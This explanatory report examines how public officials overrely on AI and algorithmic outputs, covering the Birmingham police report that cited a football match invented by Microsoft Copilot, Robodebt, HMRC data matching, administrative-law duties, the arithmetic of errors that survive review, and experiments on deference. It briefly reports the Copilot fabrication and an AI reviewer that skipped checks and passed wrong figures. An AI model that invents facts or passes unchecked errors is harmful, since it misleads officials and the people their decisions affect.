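# Overreliance on AI outputs in public decisions and how technical flaws become legal and political risks

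## What counts as overreliance on AI in a public decision

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to flag suspected fraud, score people for risk, search for facts and draft documents, and officials then act on the results. In October 2025 West Midlands Police, an English force, sent a report on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on public events. The report cited a November 2023 match between the club and West Ham United that never took place. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that a police interviewee blamed the error on a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

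A public decision is an act or formal recommendation by a public body that affects people's rights, money or freedom, or that sets policy. The definition includes recommendations because courts can examine them too, as *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide for British civil servants, notes. An AI output is anything the system produces for the official, such as a score, flag, classification, answer, citation or draft. Human review is a step at which an official can accept, change or reject that output before it takes effect. The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject.

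### How outputs go wrong

A technical flaw is a fault in a system's data, rules, model or use that makes an output wrong. Each of these four kinds of flaw needs different checks.

The simplest flaw is a rule that someone coded wrongly. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated what welfare recipients supposedly owed by averaging their income. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) calls this method spurious. Averaging makes a person who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half appear to have earned a steady wage all year. The error recurs wherever the rule applies, so working through one file by hand can expose it.

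Bad or mismatched data can make a sound rule produce wrong results. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, compared Child Benefit records with Home Office travel data to find people who were no longer eligible. In the first rollout, in 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and confirmed ineligibility in 38% of the matches it investigated, compared with 54% in the pilot, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The exercise saved £60 million. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that it also stopped payments without warning to more than 8,000 people who were entitled to them. Asking the claimants first would have caught many of these errors.

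Neither system depended on AI in the strict sense. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative law, uses the wider term "algorithmic decision making" for such tools. The official at the end of the process faces much the same problem whether the tool is called AI or an algorithm.

An official can rely too heavily on a statistical prediction even when the model works correctly. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 70 out of 100 people with a certain record will miss a court date. The other 30 will turn up, but the official cannot identify them from the score. Only the facts of the individual case can help, and the score may leave out those very facts. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe a hypothetical risk score that omits a relevant factor, which the official who relies on it then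 misses too.

Fabrication, often called hallucination, is a language model's invention of a fact, event or source. Fabrications read as fluently as true statements but are often easy to check. For example, a fixture list would have been enough to check the invented West Ham match.

### Accepting what a check would have caught

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that available evidence or a reasonable check would have shown to be wrong. An official who accepts a wrong output that no reasonable check could have caught has made an error, possibly an unlawful one, but has not overrelied. What counts as "reasonable" is debatable. It is reasonable to expect an official to look up one citation, but it may not be reasonable to expect them to reinvestigate the two-hundredth fraud flag of the week. In that case, the fault probably lies with whoever set the workload.

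Psychologists distinguish two errors that overreliance can cause. A commission error occurs when someone acts on wrong advice, as when a caseworker stops a benefit because of a false flag. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a caseworker overlooks a child at risk because the file carried no flag. Omissions are harder to find afterwards. A person who loses a benefit has a reason to complain, but a missing alarm gives the caseworker nothing to override, so the override rate does not include it.

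Many of these errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and contrary evidence too little. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, finds that the bias persists with new AI tools (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). In aviation and monitoring work, older automation without AI led people into both kinds of error. Evidence of the bias with AI comes from highly automated tasks and from assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

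Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that randomised 2,784 people on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort and when they held a favourable view of AI. Another study is more worrying for anyone who relies on human review to catch AI errors. Three months after clinicians began using AI support, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%. Bengio and colleagues caution that research on this loss of skill is at an early stage, and that independent researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems.

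None of those settings is a government office, so whether a benefits officer behaves like a pilot or a radiologist has to be studied separately. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 2012 review of 74 papers that found automation bias across many fields, but research on public administration came only later. Zerilli and colleagues examined 35 systematic reviews on AI in government and were surprised by how little of that literature dealt with the bias.

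Automation bias is a tendency, while overreliance is an act that can happen without that tendency. Kazim and Tomlinson report from the psychological literature that people under a heavy mental load may rely on a system they do not trust. The load can come from too many tasks at once or from a single task whose result is hard to verify. Training officials to be more sceptical will do little for someone who is already sceptical and has no time.

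### Three things that resemble overreliance

Accepting an output is often the right thing to do. Automated support frequently improves decisions, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that human interference can make the results worse where a system performs substantially better than people. A low override rate is therefore ambiguous. If reviewers change 2 outputs in 100, they may have caught the only 2 errors, or they may have caught 2 of 20 and let 18 through. Telling these cases apart requires an independent count of the errors, which is usually the hardest number to get.

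The law also limits justified reliance. Zerilli and colleagues recommend that agencies bar staff from interfering with outputs on the parts of a task that machines do better. This advice is sensible for arithmetic but poorly suited to decisions where the law gives an official discretion, and the same guide warns that uncritical reliance there is probably unlawful. The Council of Europe likewise advises against full automation wherever a public body has discretion.

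Confirmation bias, unlike automation bias, comes from what the official already believes. Jacques (2026), in *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, gives the police inspectorate's definition of it as a tendency to read new information as support for an existing belief. Cooke concluded that this bias affected the police assessment in Birmingham. Of the eight inaccuracies Cooke listed in the force's report, only the invented match was linked to an AI tool. A useful test is whether an official would still accept the same output if it supported the opposite conclusion. An official with automation bias would, while one with confirmation bias would start checking it.

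Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, treat it as a bias separate from automation bias. The distinction matters in practice because an official who defers to everything spreads a system's errors over everyone it scores, while one who defers selectively concentrates them on people the official already thought badly of.

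An official may also use a tool to reach a result they already wanted. Such an official is not mistaken about the output and may not care whether it is right. The law treated this conduct as misuse of power long before AI, and the Council of Europe gives the example of a village mayor who refuses a bar licence to protect a bar the mayor owns. A convenient risk score would make it easier for such a mayor to hide the motive. The order of events is often the best evidence of misuse, though it seldom settles the matter. Birmingham's advisory group advised against admitting away fans eight days before it received the report with the invented match. Even so, Cooke thought the commanders had the report's errors in mind when they made their recommendation, and attributed the failure to bias.

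Whether a wrong output in an official document shows overreliance depends on what the official could have found out, whether the official would have accepted the opposite answer, and whether the decision came before the output.

### What the law requires of the decision

Administrative law governs relations between government and citizens. Its details differ between countries, but the core requirements are similar, and most of them existed before computers.

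A public body needs legal authority for what it does, and must use its powers for the purpose the legislature intended. Lawyers call action outside those limits *ultra vires*, "beyond the powers". Using software does not extend a public body's powers, so if a statute allows an agency to recover actual overpayments, a program's estimate of overpayments does not entitle the agency to recover the estimated amount.

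An official given discretion by law must judge each case individually, and fetters that discretion by treating a rule or an AI output as binding. The Government Legal Department describes a visa case that involved the same underlying mistake but no AI. The Home Office refused a man's second application simply because it had refused his first, although he had sent considerable new evidence, and the court held the refusal irrational. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that an official who follows an automated prompt without reflection could fetter discretion in the same way. Zerilli and colleagues warn that the official may also in effect hand the decision to the company that wrote the software, which the law may not permit.

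A calculation can follow its rule exactly and still lead to an unlawful decision. Britain's Universal Credit benefit depends on earnings in each monthly period, and some claimants' benefit varied sharply when a weekend or bank holiday moved their payday. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that the calculation applied the regulations correctly. It still found the minister's refusal to fix the problem irrational, though it stressed that the threshold for irrationality is very high.

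Officials must also rely on accurate and current information, consider what is relevant and disregard what is not. A factual error may be enough for a court to overturn a decision that rests on it, even if the official had no reason to suspect the source. Overreliance may add a further ground for challenge if the official could easily have checked the fact, because public bodies have a duty to inquire sufficiently before they decide.

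People affected by a decision should have a chance to give their side and should then receive reasons for it. For algorithmic decisions, the Council of Europe wants those reasons to cover both the logic of the system and the logic of the decision in the individual case, so a general account of how the algorithm works is not enough. An official who accepted a score without understanding it can explain little about either. The handbook also holds the public authority fully responsible for the outcome, because a machine cannot be held accountable.

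A route of appeal or review comes last. In Britain, a court that finds a decision unlawful usually quashes it, treating it as if it had never existed, and sends it back to the body that made it. Judges do not normally substitute their own decision, so the authority can sometimes reach the same result again on proper grounds.

How well these principles suit AI is disputed. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compares national systems and concludes that automation has changed the old guarantees without cancelling them, and that traceability and human oversight are emerging as new standards beside them. Ruschemeier (2023), in *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector*, objects that the law addresses fully automated decisions but overlooks those in which a human takes part at some stage, which is where automation bias operates. The Law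 Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. The New Zealand Law Commission acknowledges in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) that New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject.

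### Legal risk and political risk

A public decision can carry legal risk, political risk or both. Legal risk is the chance that a court annuls the decision, or that the public body must pay, repay or answer for it in court. Political risk is the chance of lost office, failed policy, parliamentary censure or lost public trust.

A lawful decision can still end the career of the person who made it if the public learns that it relied on an invented fact. In Birmingham, the political damage came before any court ruling. After Cooke's letter, the Home Secretary told MPs that a "failure of leadership" had eroded public confidence in the force, and The National (2026) reported calls from across the political spectrum for its chief constable, Craig Guildford, to resign. By August 2026 Guildford had left the post, and the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), was investigating him and four others from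 the force.

A claimant who never learns that software flagged their case has little reason to challenge the flag, so an unlawful practice can run for years. The Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that the Project's register of algorithmic tools in British administrative decision-making listed 55 as of 2025, and warns that such systems may develop unlawfully without judicial scrutiny.

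This unevenness is a reason to read different kinds of evidence together. Inquiries and judgments can trace a failure from the faulty output to consequences such as a ruined career, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed. Experimenters know which answers were wrong, but their volunteers don't have a caseload or answer to a minister. Office records come from officials working under real pressure, but usually lack an independent check on who was right.

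## How often wrong outputs survive human review

Officials who review AI outputs correct some errors and introduce others, so review improves decisions only when the corrections outnumber the new errors. Suppose a public body decides N cases with an AI system and an official reviews every output. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and o the chance that the reviewer turns a right output into a wrong decision. The expected number of wrong decisions is

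N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o]

The first term represents wrong outputs that survive review, and the second represents errors that reviewers add. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 cases with e = 4%, c = 30% and o = 1%, the system produces 4,000 wrong outputs. Reviewers correct 1,200 of these and let 2,800 through. They also wrongly change 960 of the 96,000 correct outputs, so 3,760 decisions are wrong in total.

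Without review, 4,000 decisions would have been wrong. Officials read 100,000 files and reduced that number by 240. They overrode 2.16% of the outputs, and 44% of those overrides were mistakes.

Because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1 in this example, one extra percentage point of o (the share of right outputs that reviewers overturn) adds 960 wrong decisions, while one extra point of c (the share of wrong outputs they correct) removes only 40. Review reduces wrong decisions only while e (the system's error rate) is above o/(c + o), or about 3.2% here. If engineers halved the error rate to 2% and the reviewers' rates stayed the same, there would be 2,380 wrong decisions with review and 2,000 without it.

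A value of 1% for o may be too low. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors but also disputed 10% of correct outputs. If officials disputed outputs at those rates and acted on every dispute, the 100,000 cases would end in 11,840 wrong decisions. However, the experts did not always act when they disagreed, and often left their own rating unchanged after noticing an error. Counting only the disputes they acted on would lower both c and o.

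### Officials working alone

If officials without AI got 8% of the same cases wrong, they would make 8,000 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as with the system and its imperfect reviewers. The 8% is also an assumption, but records of ordinary administration make it believable.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases that the Superior Court of Los Angeles had decided against defendants, most of whom never respond to such claims. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates that 27 of 49 US jurisdictions overpay or underpay food benefits by at least 6% of the money they issue, although some of those errors begin with applicants who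 leave out income.

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, base their case for automation on this kind of record. Officials tire, forget and favour information that fits their beliefs, and decisions on American disability benefits differ markedly from one official to the next. They argue that an AI tool only has to be better than the people now doing the task. The formula partly supports them. With c and o unchanged, officials using the system make fewer errors than officials alone until the system is wrong about 10% of the time, so a system slightly worse than the officials could still help them.

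Worledge and colleagues also tested an AI assistant with 66 law students, who checked debt cases against a list of seven legal requirements. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from the assistant itself. Unaided students were right 86% of the time on whether the file proved the balance owed, compared with 94% for the assistant alone and 95% for students using it. Students using the assistant did slightly worse than the assistant alone on one of the requirements.

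### Shared and scattered errors

Two ways of making decisions can produce the same number of errors but harm very different people. When a system repeats one mistake, it affects everyone with the feature that triggers it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on data labelling in which people who corrected machine suggestions left more systematic errors, while people working alone made more random ones.

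Suppose that all 4,000 wrong outputs in the first example come from a rule that mishandles irregular pay, and that 10,000 of the 100,000 claimants are paid irregularly. After review, 2,860 of those 10,000 receive a wrong decision, which is nearly 29%, compared with 1% of everyone else. If officials working alone spread their 8% error rate evenly, they would make wrong decisions for 800 people in the same group. The system therefore more than halves the total number of wrong decisions, but people with irregular pay receive about three and a half times as many.

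Shared errors are also easier to challenge together. A lawyer who proves the rule wrong for one claimant has largely proved it wrong for the rest, whereas the victims of 8,000 separate errors each need their own evidence and may never learn that others exist. A public body could therefore make fewer errors and still face more legal risk. Coglianese and Lai point out that correcting one algorithm may also be easier than retraining a large staff. Human errors follow some patterns too. Coglianese and Lai cite research showing that judges' sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race.

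### When officials treat a flag as a finding

Fraud detection needs a second calculation, because fraud is rare. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the system flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

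The system classifies about 95% of claims correctly, yet about 86% of the people it flags are innocent. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small fraction of the honest claimants is more people than most of the fraudulent ones. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same system would produce 8,000 correct flags and 4,500 false ones, and only 36% of flagged people would be innocent. To judge a flag, an agency therefore needs both the vendor's accuracy figures and the rate of fraud among the people it screens.

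The flag is a useful reason to open a file, because about one flagged claim in seven is fraudulent, compared with one in a hundred picked at random. But an agency that treats the flag as a finding of fraud and stops payment at once takes money from about six honest people for every fraudulent one. The honest claimants must then disprove a suspicion that officials have not investigated.

With weak review, most of the people penalised are still honest. If reviewers clear 30% of the false flags and wrongly clear 1% of the true ones, the agency penalises 3,465 honest people and 792 fraudulent ones. Reviewers would have to clear 84% of the false flags for half of the people penalised to be guilty.

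Officials who open only flagged files cannot catch the 200 fraudulent claims that were not flagged. Even officials who open every file may search less carefully when there is no flag. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, had volunteers look for a letter T among similar shapes while a simulated AI model drew a box around its suggested target. When the model missed the T, volunteers found it less often than people who had no model.

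Flags can work much better under more favorable assumptions, as in Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food benefits. In the simulation, each flag points to a particular discrepancy in the file, 80% of flags are right, and reviewers spend five minutes on each before confirming or dismissing it. Combining these flags with risk scores brought the error rate below 6% in 26 of the 27 high-error jurisdictions. Where risk scores alone could also reach that level, they typically took about seven times as much review time. It is still unknown whether a language model can produce flags that good from real case files.

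### Why reviewers may catch less as systems improve

The formula treats c as fixed, but c may fall as e falls, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

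*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on this effect. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other objects. Professional searchers showed no reliable advantage over novices. In most of the low-frequency conditions, 2% to 5% of cases contained a target, close to the 4% in the first example.

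The effect may be weaker in an office, because it was larger when experimenters told participants after each attempt whether they had been right, and few caseworkers get such prompt feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

Attention also fades over time. According to the blogger Vivian Voss, Norman Mackworth asked observers in 1948 to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their detection rate fell by 10% to 15% within half an hour. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

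Matzen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in people checking AI, varying the simulated model's accuracy from 50% to 95%. When the model boxed the wrong shape and there was no T in the image, volunteers only had to look inside the box to see the mistake. Nearly all saw it when the model was often wrong, but significantly fewer did at 95% accuracy. The evidence is thin, since each volunteer in the 95% group saw only two such errors, and the downward trend in a follow-up experiment was not statistically significant.

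Even a perfectly rational reviewer would check less as a system improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. If an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to undo if missed, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. Above that threshold, a better system saves the reviewer time, but the share of cases with an uncaught error stays at 0.85%. For example, when the error rate (e) falls from 4% to 2%, the share of errors caught (c) falls from 79% to 58%.

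Reviewers who overestimate a system's accuracy miss more of its errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. When told that errors were a tenth as common in the drafts as they actually were, the reviewer skipped most of the checks and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it passed no wrong figures.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that keeping reviewers vigilant gets ever more expensive as the AI improves, if their pay depends only on whether the final answers are right. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who does nothing scores almost as well as one who works hard. Under a simple payment per correct answer, the minimum cost of sustaining a given effort doubles each time the AI's error rate halves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes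 related research suggesting that an organisation might rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps staff engaged. Reviewers may also lose the skill of spotting errors. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), a more reliable AI gives them fewer failures to learn from.

A more accurate system can let fewer wrong outputs through even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If the error rate (e) falls from 4% to 2% and the share of errors that reviewers catch (c) falls from 30% to zero, 2,000 wrong outputs per 100,000 survive instead of 2,800. But where review was good to begin with, complacency can cancel the whole gain. At e = 4% and c = 80%, 800 wrong outputs survive, the same number as at e = 2% and c = 60%. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but still less than its reliability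 justified. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident and still gave its predictions too little weight.

### Caseload and the cost of disagreeing

The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues' research assistants needed 14 minutes per case to apply written guidelines. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 requests would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000.

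Lijo's model gives a rough estimate of how review time affects the share of errors caught. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who spends under two minutes per file catches 30% of the errors, and one who spends eight minutes catches 80%. For 100,000 files, the faster review takes about 3,000 hours and the slower one about 13,400. An agency that budgets for 3,000 hours has in effect chosen a c of 30%, even if its policy requires careful review.

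Disagreeing with a system can take an official more work than agreeing. The campaign group Privacy International found that British Home Office officials using an immigration tool called IPIC must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Lawyers quoted in Privacy International's complaint to the data regulator said officials sometimes accepted the tool's recommendations without recording any reasons. Requiring explanations for overrides discourages careless ones and may keep o low. But if only disagreement requires paperwork, c will probably fall as well.

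That would fit the experiment by Beck and colleagues described earlier, in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI less when doing so took extra effort. Offering some participants bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

How many errors survive review also depends on who bears the burden of correcting them. In Lijo's example, undoing a missed error takes 600 minutes, but most of that burden may fall on the claimant or an appeals office. If the reviewer counts only 60 of those minutes, checking is no longer worthwhile for any system that is wrong less than 10% of the time. The reviewer would then approve every output in the first example without checking it.

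### Where the model breaks down

The least safe assumption is that the reviewer can see the evidence needed to check the output. Chohlas-Wood separates errors that leave a trace in the file, such as a wage that does not match the payslip, from those that do not, such as missing income from a job the applicant never mentioned. A reviewer cannot find the second kind by reading the file, however carefully. If only half of the wrong outputs leave a trace, the share caught by review (c) cannot exceed 50%, and a reviewer who catches 60% of the visible errors catches only 30% of all errors.

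Sometimes the evidence needed to check an AI output exists but takes too long to examine. American public defenders face growing amounts of police video, and *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) notes that checking an AI's review of it properly could mean watching hours of footage, which defeats the purpose of using the AI. Worledge and colleagues addressed this problem in their assistant by linking each recommendation to quotations and tables in the original filings, though such links can only lead to evidence already in the file. Students using the assistant still accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of its mistakes.

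Extra reviewers cannot supply missing evidence either, and they may help less than expected even when the evidence is there. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of catching an error, judge independently and decide by majority vote, they catch only about 22% of errors. The vote also prevents nearly all mistaken overrides, so total wrong decisions still fall, to about 3,165. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same limit in experiments, where adding judgments did not reduce misses once individuals were already missing more than half the targets. Real reviewers are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because they read the same file and often have the same training.

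The error rate can also change without anyone noticing. Coglianese and Lai warn that a model trained in stable conditions may fail when circumstances change, as an economic forecast might in a pandemic. An agency that measured e at 4% before a change in the benefit rules does not know the value of e afterwards, and its reviewers will keep trusting the old figure until someone checks a fresh sample.

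The formula also gives every error the same weight and assumes each case has a right answer. Coglianese and Lai would accept some extra mistakes in sorting letters if automation made the work much cheaper, but not in identifying safety risks on oil rigs. Stopping a family's only income is worse than overpaying a claimant by a few pounds. Where the law gives officials discretion, two careful people can reach different lawful decisions on the same facts, so an auditor may be unable to tell which outputs were wrong.

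## Experiments on whether officials follow wrong advice

Researchers have used experiments on officials and AI to study two separate questions. In some experiments, people receive the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, to test whether they defer more to the algorithm. In others, people receive both right and wrong advice, to test whether they notice the errors. An official who believes all advice, whether from a human or a machine, would show no special deference to AI in the first kind of experiment but would catch none of its mistakes in the second.

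### The same score from an algorithm or an expert

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments with 2,854 people in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate.

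The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, and their written evaluations were positive, mixed and negative. The teacher who scored 4 had the positive evaluation in some versions and the mixed one in the others, and this contradiction between score and evaluation was the warning signal. Participants who dismissed this teacher anyway counted as following the score. The idea came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good record.

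Two of the experiments used ordinary citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards, and the third used civil servants. The last two experiments also varied the teacher's name. The rows on names cover only participants of Dutch descent.

| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Citizens, February 2020 (605) | Citizens, March 2020 (904) | Civil servants, February 2021 (1,345) |
|---|---|---|---|
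| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from human experts | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch name | not compared | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name | not compared | 12.3% | 5.0% |

In the two experiments with citizens, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was large enough to detect a gap of about five percentage points, so a slight preference for algorithms remains possible. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that none of the three experiments shows automation bias, which they define as following an algorithm more readily than a person when the same evidence contradicts the advice.

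The experiments don't show that people can spot a bad score, because nobody knew whether the score was bad. Participants had to weigh a prediction described as 95% accurate against a few lines from a personnel officer. In each group, between 77% and 89% dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. If that accuracy figure had been true, many participants may well have dismissed the wrong teacher.

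### When the teacher's name changed

To test selective adherence, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, in half the cases. Citizens dismissed her 12.3% of the time when she had this name and 8.6% of the time when she had a typical Dutch name. The evidence for this gap is modest. It was statistically significant on the one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance (p = 0.042) but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083). When they excluded participants who had not read the task properly, the rates fell to 9.5% and 7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

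Most of this gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score, although later accounts often cite the result as proof that people follow algorithms selectively. In that group, 12.9% dismissed El Amrani and 6.2% dismissed the teacher with a Dutch name. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the score, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The researchers had predicted a larger gap with algorithmic advice, reasoning that an algorithm's apparent neutrality would give people permission to act on prejudice. Because the difference between the two gaps was not significant (p = 0.147), they conclude that the bias occurs with both kinds of advice. The data are also compatible with a bias that occurs mainly with human advice.

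The name El Amrani also never appeared beside a 6 or an 8, so the experiment cannot distinguish people who trusted a low score more when it fitted a stereotype from people who would have dismissed a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score. American experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite, provide stronger support for the first explanation. Their lay participants followed a risk score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

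Civil servants reversed the pattern, dismissing El Amrani in 5.0% of cases and the teacher with a Dutch name in 8.3%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the childcare benefits scandal had made them more alert. The Dutch government had resigned over it in mid-January 2021, after tax officials relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the survey began on 2 February. A third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms distrusted the algorithm less. Among them, 6.9% followed it and 8.8% followed the experts, which is not a significant difference.

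This explanation is plausible, but the design cannot confirm it. Nobody had run the experiment on civil servants before the scandal. The citizens of March 2020 were different people as well as an earlier group, and the researchers also had to drop the attention check and use only the sharpest contradiction between score and evaluation. Civil servants who knew about government algorithms may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

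Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also consider whether civil servants gave the answers they thought proper because a panel linked to the government had invited them. That would also explain why the civil servants spared El Amrani whether the score came from an algorithm or from experts. Repeating the survey on the same panel years later would at least show whether the effect fades.

### Cadets and wrong advice about aircraft

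In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) used advice that was plainly right or wrong. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. An AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

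Wrong AI advice led cadets to change their answer in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the advice was correct in many of the trials. In trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (plausible range 4% to 12%) and the public 18.2% (15% to 21%).

Neither the cadets nor the public deferred significantly more to AI than to the human analyst. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while the public changed theirs 12.1% of the time after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice. The public still accepted almost a fifth of the AI's wrong advice.

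Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which the researchers interpret as well-judged trust. Relying more on tested advisers is sensible outside the laboratory, but it did not help in the experiment because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of what they said about testing.

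The groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public. Most importantly, cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI. But knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that it protected the cadets.

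The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change.

### Advice that fits what professionals expect

In an experiment reported in *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 working Dutch police officers to help seal off the area after a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to go. Interviews with other officers had established which place would seem natural. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expected the suspects to escape by motorway.

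Officers trusted the system more when it recommended the place they expected. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was about 5.3 for expected recommendations and between 4.7 and 5.0 for unexpected ones. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Even unexpected recommendations scored above the middle of the scale, so the paper goes too far in concluding that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

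Neither place was the wrong answer, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would catch an error. It does suggest that officers who check a system against their intuition will tend to question it where the two disagree and miss errors that match their intuition. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because one group happened, by chance, to trust technology more. Officers who received expected advice without an explanation scored up to 0.6 points higher on general trust in technology than those who received unexpected advice without one. The gap between the same two groups in trust in the recommendation was 0.53.

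A short explanation of the recommendation had no significant effect on trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) found that explanations combining text and pictures raised retired police officers' trust in a predictive policing tool without improving their decisions.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

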